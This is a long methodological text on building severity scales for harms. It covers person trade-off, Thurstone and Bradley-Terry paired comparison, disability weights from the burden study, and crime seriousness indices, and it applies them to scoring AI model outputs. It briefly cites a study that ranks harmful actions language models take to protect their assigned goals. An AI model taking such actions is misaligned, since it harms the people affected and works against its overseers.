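Salomon and Murray tried to get around these problems by combining the person trade-off with three other methods: the time trade-off, a visual scale on which raters mark how good a health state is, and the standard gamble, in which they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Answers to each method depend on something besides health, such as how much people dislike risk in the case of the standard gamble. Salomon and Murray assumed that people have a "pure" valuation of health, and that the answers to each method are related to it by a curve of a known type. They then estimated the valuations and the curves together by finding the values that made the observed answers most likely.

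Nord, Menzel and Richardson (2006), in *Multi-method approach to valuing health states*, objected that pure valuations of health are only ordinal. They argued that people can say deafness is worse than a broken finger, but that there is no fact about how much worse it is until someone specifies what to trade for it, such as years of life or numbers of people. The estimated values cannot serve as weights for years of life, even though they look like measurements on an interval or ratio scale.

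Suppose two conditions get answers of 0.04 and 0.16 by some method. One analyst could assume that the answers equal the true severities. Another could assume that they equal the squares of the true severities, which would then be 0.2 and 0.4. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, but the worse condition is four times as severe as the other under the first and only twice as severe under the second. Adding more methods doesn't help if the analyst can change all the curves relating severity to answers in the same way. The choice between the two sets of weights then depends on the type of curve the analyst chose in advance.

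Nord and colleagues also argued that if the distances between pure valuations were meaningful, people should be able to state them directly, and the indirect approach would be unnecessary. This argument is less convincing, because scientists measure many things that people can't report accurately, and several imperfect measures can be better than one. Salomon and Murray's method would be better supported if separate evidence fixed the curves, such as an independent measurement of how much each rater dislikes risk. Without such evidence, the weights depend on an assumption that can't be tested using the raters' answers.

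In the 2010 round of the burden study, researchers no longer used the person trade-off itself. They built the scale from paired comparisons and anchored it with a related question, called population health equivalence.

### Asking the question about AI harms

A developer could ask raters how many people would have to be defrauded with a model's help to be as bad as one person being led by a model into self-injury. Raters answer in numbers of people, which they understand better than the points used in magnitude estimation. The question also resembles a decision the developer faces, since engineers who spend a month preventing fraud can't spend that month preventing self-injury.

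Raters might choose between two equally expensive changes to a model. Change A would prevent 100 people from each losing $2,000 to a scam and never getting it back. Change B would prevent 100 people from injuring themselves badly enough to need hospital treatment, with full recovery after a month. Most raters will probably choose B. The interviewer then increases the number of people in A until the rater can't decide. If this happens at 4,000, one self-injury counts as much as 40 frauds.

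Few people can produce a number like 4,000 unaided, so it helps to reach it in steps. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes a procedure that would transfer well. The interviewer first offered a choice between two groups of equal size, such as 100 people who would each gain one year of healthy life and 100 who would each gain ten. Anyone who chose the smaller gain could reconsider or leave the survey. For everyone else, follow-up choices repeatedly narrowed the range in which they might value the two groups equally. Half of the questionnaires presented the tasks in reverse order to check whether the starting point influenced the answers.

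The builder of an AI severity scale should make similar checks. If raters who start with small numbers of fraud victims settle on 500 and those who start with large numbers settle on 8,000, the starting number has influenced the answer more than the harms have. The ratio should also stay the same whatever the size of the reference group, so a rater who equates 100 self-injuries with 4,000 frauds should equate 10 with 400. If the ratio changes with group size, the builder can't use the same one for small and large incidents.

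### Whose lives count

Raters also respond to who the people are. If the description says that the fraud victims are retired and the people who injure themselves are 15, a ratio of 40 reflects both the harms and the raters' feelings about age. Some raters may also judge who deserves help, because they think that a fraud victim should have been more careful or that people who injure themselves are partly responsible. To keep these judgments out of a score for damage, the builder can describe both groups as having the same mix of ages and states of health, and say that none of them was at fault. The builder should also give some raters a version with different victims. If the ratio drops from 40 to 20 when the fraud victims become single parents, raters may be valuing the people differently, or imagining that the same $2,000 loss does more damage to a poor family. Asking raters for their reasons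 can help distinguish these two explanations.

The builder of a scale has to decide openly whether a disabled person's death counts for less, because raters' answers can't settle it. Suppose a model gives fatal medical advice to two people who would each have lived another 20 years, one of them with a disability weighted 0.6. A score based on healthy years lost would be 8 for the disabled person's death and 20 for the other. A developer who used that score would give less priority to a fault that mainly kills disabled users, who may well ask for the most medical advice. The burden study's rule for deaths avoids this by counting every year of life lost in full. Counting each death equally also avoids it, but ignores age as well. Neither rule requires a question like PTO1.

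### When raters refuse to trade

Some raters will say that no number of frauds is as bad as one death, and others will refuse to compare people at all. Such answers are common even when the stakes are lower. In *Trading people versus trading time*, the upper quartile of answers comparing leg pain with shortness of breath was infinite, so roughly a quarter or more of that group would not accept any number of leg pain cures as equal to curing shortness of breath.

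An interviewer can ask whether the rater would still prefer to prevent one death if the alternative were to protect a million people from fraud. A rater who changes their mind had a limit after all. But they may also have started to imagine consequences that the description leaves out, such as some of the million people losing their homes after losing $2,000 each. The interviewer should therefore repeat that the description covers all the consequences.

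The builder should record at least four kinds of answer separately: a finite number, a judgment that groups of the same size are equal, a judgment that no number is enough, and a refusal to answer. In the paraplegia question, equal numbers was the most considered answer many people could give, although it can easily be mistaken for a lack of effort. Refusals contain no ratio, so the builder should count them separately and record any reasons the raters give.

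The answer "no number is enough" contains information, and how the analyst handles it can decide the result. Suppose five raters say how many frauds equal one death: 100, 500, 2,000, "no number" and "no number". If the analyst drops the last two answers, the median is 500. If the analyst treats them as larger than any finite answer, the median is 2,000. Replacing each with a million gives a mean of 400,520, which depends almost entirely on the choice of a million. The median of 2,000 is the best of these figures because it uses all five answers and needs no invented number. If three of the five had said "no number", there would be no finite median, and the scale's builder should report frauds and deaths separately instead of publishing a ratio that most raters rejected.

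## Asking which is worse: paired comparison

Raters who refuse to say how many frauds equal one death can usually still say which of the two is worse. In paired comparison, they only have to choose the worse harm, and the builder works out the scale from how the answers split. Choices alone don't establish a zero point or ratios between harms, so the builder has to get both from another source.

### From choices to distances

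The psychologist L. L. Thurstone scaled crimes this way decades before Sellin and Wolfgang. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and had them underline the more serious offence in each pair. Thurstone reasoned that if 90 percent of people call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55 percent call B worse than C, then A and B must be further apart in seriousness than B and C.

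To turn such shares into distances, Thurstone assumed that an offence does not seem equally serious to everyone. Its apparent seriousness varies around an average, following the bell curve of the normal distribution, and each rater picks whichever offence seems worse at that moment. The further apart the two averages are, the less often the milder offence seems worse. In symbols:

share who call A worse than B = Φ((a − b) / σ)

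Here a and b are the average seriousness of the two offences, σ is the standard deviation of the difference in their seriousness, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. Statisticians call this a probit model. If σ is the unit of the scale, each share corresponds to one distance between a and b.

Suppose raters compare three model outputs:

| Pair | Share who call the second output worse | Distance |
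|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 2 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Outputs 2 and 3 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Outputs 1 and 3 | 98% | 2.1 |

The two short distances add up to about the long one, so the outputs fit on a line at roughly 0, 1 and 2. If only 84 percent had called output 3 worse than output 1, no three positions would have matched all the shares. With more outputs, a computer finds the positions that best fit all the shares.

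Many AI researchers use the Bradley-Terry model instead, which replaces the bell curve with a similar one:

share who call A worse than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

In this model, the odds multiply along the line. A share of 84 percent at each step means odds of 5.25 to 1, so output 3 should beat output 1 by 5.25 × 5.25, or about 27.6 to 1. That is a share of 96.5 percent, against 97.7 percent in the probit model. Judgments from a few hundred raters could hardly distinguish the two shares, and the choice between the models rarely matters much.

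The term "strength" can mislead, though. *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025), which uses Bradley-Terry to score people's symptoms, uses it for the hidden score of each item. Some software instead reports e^a as the strength, which looks like a ratio scale. But if one output has 5.25 times the strength of another, raters call it worse 5.25 times as often as they call it milder, which does not necessarily mean it does 5.25 times the damage.

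### Agreement and severity

The distances between harms on the scale show how consistently people judge one harm to be worse than another. They equal differences in severity only if people's judgements of every harm vary by the same amount.

This fails in some cases. If one output costs a user $1,000 and another costs $1,010, nearly everyone will call the second worse. With 98 percent agreement, the two would be as far apart as outputs 1 and 3 above, although they differ by $10. Or half of the raters might think a wrongful arrest is much worse than a broken leg, while the other half think the opposite. The distance would then be zero, although nobody considers the two harms equal.

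Thurstone knew that assuming equal variation was not "theoretically satisfactory", but without it the calculation was too unwieldy to do by hand. The assumption affected his predictions. Forgery scored 1.562 and seduction, which was then a crime, scored 2.273. If opinions about all offences varied equally, this difference of 0.71 would mean that 76 percent of students called seduction worse, but 82 percent did. When Thurstone estimated the variation for each offence separately, he found that opinions about these two varied less than average, which raised his prediction to 83 percent.

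Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* describes the variation in how an item is judged, which he called discriminal dispersion, as the item's ambiguity. A vague description therefore biases the scale as well as adding noise. If raters picture different events when they read "dangerous medical advice", their answers will be closer to an even split, and the output will end up too close to its neighbours on the scale.

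Careless raters also distort the distances. Suppose a fifth of raters answer at random. A share of 84 percent then becomes 77 percent, which shrinks the distance from 1.0 to about 0.7. A share of 98 percent becomes 88 percent, which shrinks the distance from 2.1 to about 1.2. The longer distance shrinks more, so the worst harms look less exceptional than attentive raters think they are.

The scale also has no natural zero. Thurstone set zero at vagrancy, the offence students judged least serious, only to avoid negative numbers. On his scale, seduction appears to be 1.46 times as serious as forgery. If he had set zero one unit lower, the scale would have fitted the students' choices just as well, but the ratio would have been 1.28.

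### The 2010 burden study

For the 2010 disability weights, Salomon and colleagues replaced the person trade-off with paired comparison because they wanted answers from the general public, including people with little education. They interviewed 13,902 adults in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Of the participants in Bangladesh, 43 percent had never been to school, and many of them would probably have struggled with PTO1 and PTO2.

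Each participant in the household surveys read 15 pairs of short descriptions and said which person was healthier. The 220 health states make 24,090 possible pairs, so each participant saw only a tiny fraction of them. A computer chose the pairs at random, and the researchers estimated the positions of all the states together from 379,492 answers. They could therefore place two states relative to each other even if nobody had compared them directly, by using the states that both had been paired with.

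The researchers used Thurstone's probit approach. Salomon and colleagues later explained, much as Thurstone had, that people are likely to disagree about which of two similar states is healthier and to agree when the states are very different. But the resulting scale had the same limitation as Thurstone's. It could show that deafness was closer to mild back pain than to severe depression, but not how any of them compared with full health or death, and the DALY formula requires both comparisons.

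### Attaching the scale to full health and death

To supply these reference points, the researchers added population health equivalence questions about 30 of the states to one of the four versions of the web survey. According to Haagsma and colleagues, who copied the web questionnaire for their European surveys, each question compared two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that is not fatal but causes lifelong health problems. Participants said which programme benefited the population's health more.

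This is a person trade-off posed as a choice between two programmes, and as in PTO2, 5,000 people correspond to a weight of 0.2. Someone who prefers the second programme at that number must think the weight is higher than 0.2, and someone who prefers the first must think it is lower. The researchers estimated a weight for each of the 30 states from many such answers.

They then had two numbers for each of these states, a position from the paired comparisons and a weight from the equivalence questions, and used a regression to find the line connecting the two. They did not fit the line to the weights themselves but to their logits:

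logit of a weight w = ln(w / (1 − w))

The logit maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The researchers chose it because earlier evidence suggested that disability weights follow a bell curve on this scale. Converting back from the logit also keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the fitted line is logit = −2 + 1.5 × position, with higher positions for worse states. The weights for three evenly spaced states would be:

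| Position | Logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 | 0.029 |
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

The states are one unit apart, but the weights differ by 0.09 at the mild end and 0.26 at the severe end. A straight line through the two higher weights would have given the mildest state an impossible weight of −0.14, so some kind of curve was needed. But the curve has a large effect, because it turns equal distances between mild states into roughly equal ratios between their weights, and the raters never said anything about ratios. If the slope were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the mildest weight would be a third higher, at 0.039, and the estimated burden of that condition would rise by the same proportion.

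Finally, the researchers converted the logits back to the ordinary scale. For each state, they drew random values around its logit, with a spread that matched the differences between the surveys, then converted each value to a weight and took the average. Because the conversion curve is bent, this average differs from the weight at the central logit. If a state's logit were equally likely to be −4.5 or −2.5, the two weights would be 0.011 and 0.076, with an average of 0.043, while the middle logit of −3.5 converts to only 0.029. Disagreement between the surveys therefore raises the weights of mild states.

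The procedure's weakest part is the source of its anchor. All of the equivalence answers came from volunteers in the web survey, 93 percent of whom had higher education. In the household surveys, the share was 4 percent in Bangladesh and 1 percent in Tanzania. Villagers in both countries helped decide the order of the states and the distances between them, but not how any state compared with death. Salomon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether people in different countries would make the same trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions.

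### The resulting weights

Some of the new weights were very different from those in the previous version of the burden study:

| Condition | Previous weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

For a million people living with infertility, the estimated annual loss falls from 180,000 healthy years to about 10,000. A health ministry that ranked its programmes by DALYs would then have had almost no reason to treat infertility.

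The scaling is only one possible cause. The study also had new raters and a new question, and someone asked who is "healthier" may well consider a person who cannot have children healthy. The researchers suggested that the weight for blindness fell partly because they asked about health rather than wellbeing. Still, many of the states whose weights fell were at the mild end, where the result depends most on the scaling curve.

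The choice of method has long affected disability weights. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 sets of weights, and only the 2010 set came from paired comparisons. The weight for severe depression ranged from 0.147 to 0.83, and the weights for similar mild conditions could differ by a factor of two or more. The studies also used different judges and descriptions, so the review cannot isolate the effect of the questions.

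The 2010 weights also have wide uncertainty intervals. Acute schizophrenia has the highest weight, 0.756, with a 95 percent interval from 0.571 to 0.894, so a year in that state could count as seven to almost eleven months of lost life. For primary infertility, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.021, with the upper end about four times the lower.

The anchor is probably responsible for much of the width of these intervals. With 30,000 participants, each state appeared in roughly 3,400 comparisons on average, which should fix its position on the choice scale fairly well. In the European surveys, which had about as many participants but took the 2010 weights as given, the interval for severe multiple sclerosis was about half as wide.

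Even a wide interval covers only some of the uncertainty, because it assumes that the descriptions, question and curve stay the same. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a recent study, reports a weight of 0.341 for acute schizophrenia, far below the 2010 interval and below its own weight of 0.468 for the milder residual state. The Dutch researchers had modified some descriptions, which might explain part of the drop.

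### Nord's objection

Nord, who had also criticised the vague meaning of "health", objected that the researchers had turned ordinal choices into weights that supposedly had ratio properties. He argued that they had neither validated this step nor explained it well enough for readers to judge whether the results were plausible.

The study team had a reasonable case for its approach. The question was simple enough for almost anyone to answer, the statistical method was standard, and the weights no longer depended on a small group of health professionals. Respondents' choices were also largely consistent across surveys, but that consistency is no evidence that the choices were correctly converted into weights.

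Nord seems to be right about the ratios. The study gives good evidence for the order of the conditions and some for their rough spacing. The claim that twenty years with a condition equal one lost year of life depends on a few answers given online and an assumed curve. The team could have tested the curve by fitting it to 20 of the 30 anchored states and predicting the equivalence answers for the other 10. Accurate predictions would have answered much of his objection.

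The European surveys of 2013 tested the equivalence questions on a broader public, with poor results. A person who gives a condition a weight of 0.3 should prefer the life-saving programme when the second programme covers 1,500 people, which is equivalent to preventing 450 deaths, and should switch long before it covers 10,000, which is equivalent to preventing 3,000. Haagsma and colleagues found that increasing the number from 1,500 to 10,000 raised the share choosing the second programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated participants and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the condition also made surprisingly little difference. They concluded that many people had probably answered at random, and that the question might not suit web surveys of the general public.

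They therefore discarded these answers and took the anchor from the earlier study. For the 172 states that both studies had described in the same words, they fitted a flexible curve (loess) relating their own positions to the logits of the 2010 weights, then read the weights of all their states off this curve. Loess does not require a straight line, but any error in the 2010 weights carries over to the new ones. As they pointed out, their study contains no new information about how non-fatal conditions compare with death.

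Salomon and colleagues reused the 2010 equivalence answers for the 2013 global weights and conceded that the anchor depended on a small number of responses. The Dutch researchers then anchored their weights to the 2013 ones. Tens of thousands of people have compared health states in these studies, but the estimate of how far those states are from death still comes from one version of one web survey. Haagsma and colleagues suggested using the time trade-off or the standard gamble instead, or having health professionals recalibrate the weights, but saw drawbacks in each.

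### Choosing pairs of model outputs

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) builds a Bradley-Terry scale for harmful actions by AI models. The rater was a language model, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. It compared all 231 possible pairs of 22 harms, ranging from a ten-minute delay to the deaths of 100 people. The final ranking agreed with 98 percent of the individual comparisons on which harm was worse.

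Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical with human raters. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, but 200 make 19,900. A builder can leave out most pairs, as the burden study did. If 200 raters each judge 15 pairs drawn from 100 outputs, each output appears in 60 comparisons. Each score then has a standard error of very roughly 0.2 units, if the outputs in most pairs are fairly close in severity. To halve the error, the builder needs four times as many comparisons.

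Close pairs are the most useful for measuring how far apart harms are in severity. If everyone agrees that nerve agent instructions are worse than a rude reply, the answers show the order but not the distance, because a share of 100 percent corresponds to an infinite distance. Trynes had this problem when 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compared ten crimes, from cannabis possession to murder. So many pairs produced unanimous answers that she needed a scaling method designed for incomplete data. Even a 98 to 2 split provides only about a fifth as much information about distance as an even split.

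A sensible plan is to start with a small pilot on random pairs, use it to put the outputs in a rough order, and then mostly show raters outputs that are close together in that order. Some pairs should still be further apart, to check that the short distances add up to the longer ones. Raters also have to compare different kinds of harm, because comparing frauds only with frauds and injuries only with injuries would produce two separate scales. The European surveys kept the number of comparisons even by favouring the health states that had appeared least often, and a builder can do the same with outputs.

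When students in Thurstone's study compared homicide and rape directly, 56 percent called homicide more serious. But rape came out slightly higher on the final scale, because the scale also used comparisons with the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought this reversal might be due to chance, and 56 percent of 266 people is only about two standard errors from an even split. If the order of two outputs with similar scores will decide something important, the builder should ask many raters about that pair and not rely on the scale alone.

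Thurstone told students to underline one crime in each pair even if they had to guess. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) also forbade ties when raters ranked three model outputs by harmfulness. Random guesses do little damage, because raters will choose each of two equally bad outputs about half the time. But an even split can also mean that raters hold strong and opposite views. An "about equally bad" button lets the analyst tell these cases apart. The analyst can count each such answer as half a choice for each output and report how many there were.

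Raters who are unsure may also favour whichever description comes first, though this effect was small in the health surveys. When European participants saw the same pair twice, they made the same choice 75 percent of the time if the order was unchanged and 73 percent if it was reversed. In the Dutch study, the figures were 74 and 73 percent. Randomising the order is easy and stops a small preference for one side from repeatedly counting against the same outputs. About a quarter of the choices changed within a single session even when the order did not. Some of these pairs were surely close, but the builder should repeat a few pairs to find out how often raters contradict themselves.

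The question should match the definition of severity. Jaipersaud and Creager averaged over five wordings, including which action would be "worse to perform" and which would be "more harmful". The first wording invites raters to judge how wrong an action is, and the second how much damage it does. Omitting any one wording hardly changed their ranking, but the studies of crime give good reason to expect a larger effect with people. For a damage score, a better question is "Which outcome leaves the people affected worse off?"

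### Finding a zero and an upper anchor

A scale for model outputs has a natural zero if its definition compares each output with a competent, harmless answer. An output that makes nobody worse off than that answer would scores zero. Several evaluations already have a similar category. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators label responses from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

Paired comparison cannot locate this zero. Raters will always say that a harmful output is worse than a harmless one, so the distance between them would be infinite. The builder should first ask whether each output does any harm, score it zero if it does none, and compare only the rest. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* separates harmless outputs in this way. This step still does not determine how far the mildest harm is from zero.

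At the other end, medicine has death as an obvious reference point. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the mistaken medical advice in a test of AI models using a WHO classification that runs from no harm to death. One person's death can also be the upper anchor for other model outputs, as long as scores can go above it, since an attack may kill thousands. For a shopping assistant, which is unlikely to kill anyone, the builder could instead use a specific serious loss, such as a family losing its home.

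The anchor should be an outcome described in full, not a word like "high" or the worst output found so far, which will change as soon as testers find a worse one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) shows the problem with using a word. Its scale for unsafe responses combines severity with likelihood. A response goes in the top category if its worst-case severity is "high", but in the bottom category if harm is extremely unlikely. Instructions for poisoning a reservoir fit both categories if almost nobody could carry them out.

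Jaipersaud and Creager included four concrete reference outcomes among their harms: a ten-minute wait, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and 100 deaths. A reader can then see that a harm lies between the lost income and the injury, which is easier to interpret than a score of 0.7. But the references don't show how many times worse one harm is than another. To estimate that, the builder has to ask some raters a trade-off question about a few outputs, as the burden study did, with numbers that extend well beyond the expected answers.

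The builder then has to choose a curve to estimate the severity of the remaining harms. Suppose trade-offs show that a $2,000 fraud is 1/2,000 as bad as a death and a self-injury that needs hospital treatment is 1/50 as bad. On the choice scale, a week of wrongful detention lies exactly halfway between them. If severity rises in a straight line with position, the detention is about 1/98 as bad as a death. If the logarithm of severity rises in a straight line instead, the detention is about 1/316 as bad. Both curves fit the paired comparisons equally well, but a benchmark total based on the first figure would count each detention more than three times as heavily as one based on the second.

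To decide, the builder can keep a few outputs out of the fitting and ask raters about them directly. If raters say that about 300 weeks of detention equal one death, the logarithmic curve is a good approximation, at least in that part of the scale. If their answers are far from both predictions, the builder should leave out the ratios and publish the order of the outputs and the reference outcomes each one falls between.

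## Choosing the raters and testing whether they agree

Severity scores depend on who the raters are, whatever question they are asked. The choice of raters would matter little if doctors, patients and the public gave the same answers in every country, so researchers in both fields have spent decades measuring how far raters agree. Their results often look more reassuring than they are, because the usual agreement statistics can be high even when two groups would produce very different scores.

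### Professionals, patients and the public

The 1996 disability weights came from health professionals, who know many conditions and can compare them. Salomon and colleagues point out that professionals may unwittingly include in their scores the illnesses that usually accompany a condition. For example, a doctor who reads about a heavy drinker may think of liver disease. The burden study counts liver disease separately, so it would count part of the loss twice.

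People who live with a condition know best how it limits them, but most have experienced only a few of the conditions they would have to rate, and they may have adapted to their own. Suppose someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years gives paraplegia a weight of 0.1, while people who can walk give it 0.4. The lower weight may be more accurate, because the wheelchair user has found ways to work and travel that the others can't picture. It may also understate the loss, because the wheelchair user has stopped hoping for things that paraplegia rules out. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the rating alone, so they need to ask what has changed since the injury.

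The usual argument for asking the public is that governments use the weights to set priorities, and in a democracy the public should have a say in those. This is a good argument about who has the right to decide, but it doesn't show that the public knows what deafness is like. It also requires a representative sample of the public, not volunteers in a web survey. Even a perfect sample will have far more hearing people than deaf people rating deafness.

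The choice of raters can greatly affect the results. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, describe a study in Zimbabwe that used the 22 conditions from the 1996 weighting exercise. Zimbabwean health professionals ranked the conditions much as the burden study had, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the professionals and the Zimbabwean public was only 0.34. Doctors from many countries could therefore agree closely with each other and still not represent the public in their own countries.

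An AI developer can give each group the task it does best, with specialists describing the outcomes, people who have been through a similar harm checking the descriptions, and members of the public comparing them. For a harm that falls mainly on one group, such as a racist insult, the developer should also collect separate ratings from that group, because most people in a general sample will never be the target.

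### Diseases of poverty

Specialists in neglected tropical diseases sharply criticized the early weights. These diseases are chronic infections, many caused by parasitic worms, that are common among poor people in less developed countries and rare elsewhere. King and Bertino (2008), in *Asymmetries of Poverty*, argued that the burden study systematically undervalued them. Highly educated panels had set the weights without the patients' perspective and had assumed that a disease causes the same average disability everywhere. King and Bertino argued that poverty makes an infection harder to live with and to treat.

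King and Bertino also objected that the panels had left out effects of worm infections, which can include anaemia, stunted growth and poor mental development. The burden study listed some of these as separate conditions, partly to avoid counting the same loss twice, so the infection itself looked mild. Patients would have made the same mistake if they had rated the same text, because the fault was in the descriptions and the accounting.

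When WHO asked for a review of one such disease, schistosomiasis, the reviewers thought better estimates were unlikely to change its rank. King and Bertino reasonably replied that policy-makers also use the weights to calculate costs. If treatment costs $5 per person per year and the disease has a weight of 0.005, averting one DALY costs $1,000. At a weight of 0.02, it costs $250, which a health ministry might well pay.

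One proposal was to adjust the disability weights for local poverty. But giving poor patients' conditions a higher weight also means that saving their lives averts fewer DALYs, as is already the case for disabled people. An adjustment meant to help poor patients could therefore count against them when they need emergency care.

It is better to put the context into the description. The 2010 study did this for some injuries. Losing a leg had a weight of 0.021 with treatment and 0.164 without, almost eight times as much, so analysts could estimate a higher burden for a country with few artificial limbs while using the same weights everywhere. The same approach works for AI harms. A $2,000 fraud hurts some people far more than others, but "loses a month's income" means something similar in most places. That description still leaves out savings, which the scale's builder can add.

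### Order, spacing and individuals

Before looking at the evidence, it helps to see how little a correlation can establish. Suppose two groups give these weights to three conditions:

| Condition | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although Group 2's weights are all ten times Group 1's. If 100,000 people live with condition B for a year, the burden is 3,000 DALYs by Group 1's weights and 30,000 by Group 2's. A disease that kills 200 people who each had 50 years left to live causes a burden of 10,000 DALYs. That makes it a bigger problem than condition B by Group 1's weights but a smaller one by Group 2's.

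A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, shows only whether two groups put the harms in the same order. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation also reflects whether the relative distances between the harms match. Neither shows whether the groups agree on how far each harm is from full health or death, which is the distance the DALY formula needs.

Agreement between groups is also weak evidence that individuals agree. If half the people in each of two countries rate a condition 0 and the other half rate it 0.6, both countries average 0.3, even though nobody gave it that rating.

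### Repeating the delinquency study abroad

Criminologists began testing agreement between countries soon after Sellin and Wolfgang published their index. Akman and Normandeau repeated the study to build a Canadian index (*Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada*, 1968). Velez-Diaz and Megargee compared young offenders with non-offenders in Puerto Rico. *Cultural and Sexual Differences on the Judgment of Criminal Offenses* (Hsu, 1973) reports that both studies supported the original scale and that the Canadian results matched it almost completely.

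Hsu repeated the test in Taiwan in 1968 with 239 male and 60 female university students, 248 police officers in Taipei and a group of judges. They rated 14 offences by magnitude estimation. Hsu changed car theft to motorcycle theft because few people in Taiwan had cars. He also converted the dollar amounts using a rough estimate of purchasing power, because the official exchange rate would have made each theft four times as large.

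Akman and Normandeau had distinguished a minimum and a maximum claim that such a study can test. The minimum claim is that two countries' scores form a straight line on logarithmic axes. The maximum claim is that the line also has a slope of 1, so an offence scored twice as high as another in one country is also scored twice as high in the other. The scores from Taiwan fit the minimum claim but not the maximum. Male students' scores there correlated at 0.95 with those of male students in Philadelphia, but the slope was 0.60. Where the Americans gave one offence ten times the score of another, the Taiwanese typically gave it about four times the score (10^0.6 ≈ 4). A killing scored 20 times as high as a $5 theft in Philadelphia and six times as high in Taiwan.

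Within Taiwan, the male students, police officers and judges agreed, with correlations of at least 0.91 and slopes near 1. The women differed more, scoring rape at 108 and killing at 96, while the male students scored them at 67 and 130. Hsu suggested that the women had considered what rape could do to a woman's life in Chinese society, where tradition had treated it as worse than death. The description of the offence mentioned none of these consequences, so the women may have been rating a different harm from the men. The correlation between the two sexes was 0.84, which Hsu took as a lack of similarity. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation is about 0.9 over the other 12 offences and only 60 women took part.

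A slope of 0.60 has at least two explanations. The Taiwanese students may have seen less difference between a killing and a theft, or they may simply have used a narrower range of numbers. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975), in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries*, made this criticism of a table in which Normandeau compared scores from eight countries. Normandeau expressed each score as a multiple of the score for a one-dollar theft. Pease and colleagues instead subtracted each country's median score and divided the result by the average distance from that median. The scores for an assault that causes death changed as follows:

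| Country | Multiple of a $1 theft | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 8 | 5.2 |
| Brazil | 15 | 5.3 |
| United States | 26 | 7.9 |
| England | 51 | 9.3 |
| Belgian Congo | 117 | 12.8 |

The largest score is almost 15 times the smallest in the first column, but only about two and a half times in the second. Some of this convergence is automatic, because with 18 offences in the list the formula can't give any offence a score above 18. The formula would also hide a real difference if people in one country thought killing was far worse than everything else. Pease and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not show whether people in one country take crime as a whole more seriously than people in another. They suggested that comparing ranks might be least likely to mislead.

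These studies are good evidence that people in different countries rank common crimes similarly, but they don't establish that people agree on how many times worse one crime is than another. Anyone building an AI severity score who wants to compare such multiples between countries should first have raters in each country judge the lengths of lines, which shows how each group uses numbers.

### Are intuitions about crime universal?

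Most of these lists contained thefts, assaults and killings, and people may agree less about other acts. In *Comparative Deviance* (1976), Graeme Newman compared opinions in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Yugoslavia and the United States. Nearly everyone in all six countries wanted robbery to be illegal. The share who wanted abortion to be illegal ranged from about 6 percent in Yugoslavia to about 95 percent in Indonesia. A correlation between countries would therefore depend heavily on how many acts like robbery and how many like abortion Newman had included.

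Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban argued in 2007 that people share detailed intuitions about a core of wrongdoing: physical aggression, taking property and cheating in exchanges. They had Americans rank 24 short crime scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved. Agreement was 0.95 on Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was much lower for acts outside the core, such as drug offences.

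Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman replied in 2010 that the agreement depended on how the scenarios were written. Real disputes about crime often concern what happened and what it meant, such as whether a man who killed an intruder had reason to be afraid. A scenario that settles these points leaves little to disagree about. They argued that people with different cultural values see the same events differently, in cases of violence and theft as well as drugs.

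Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. If a description states that a man shot someone who posed no threat, most people will rate it as more serious than shoplifting. Someone building a severity score can get this kind of agreement by stating the consequences in each description, but the agreement is then only about the descriptions. Two specialists who review the same conversation between a model and a troubled teenager may describe different harms, and raters can agree on how severe each description is without anyone noticing the difference.

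The range of scenarios also affects W. A list that runs from petty theft to murder will produce a high W even if raters disagree about the crimes in between. A developer who needs to order 50 outputs of moderate severity should measure agreement on those 50, without adding extreme cases such as rude replies or outputs about nerve agents.

### The pooled correlations of 2010

Salomon and colleagues reported that each of their surveys correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except the one in Bangladesh, which correlated at 0.75. They called this strong evidence against the common view that judgements of disability vary widely between cultures.

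The figures flatter the agreement, because the pool contains the survey that it is compared with. Each survey is partly correlated with itself. Suppose k surveys contribute equally to a pool, have the same spread of scores, and correlate with each other at ρ. Then:

correlation of one survey with the pool = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

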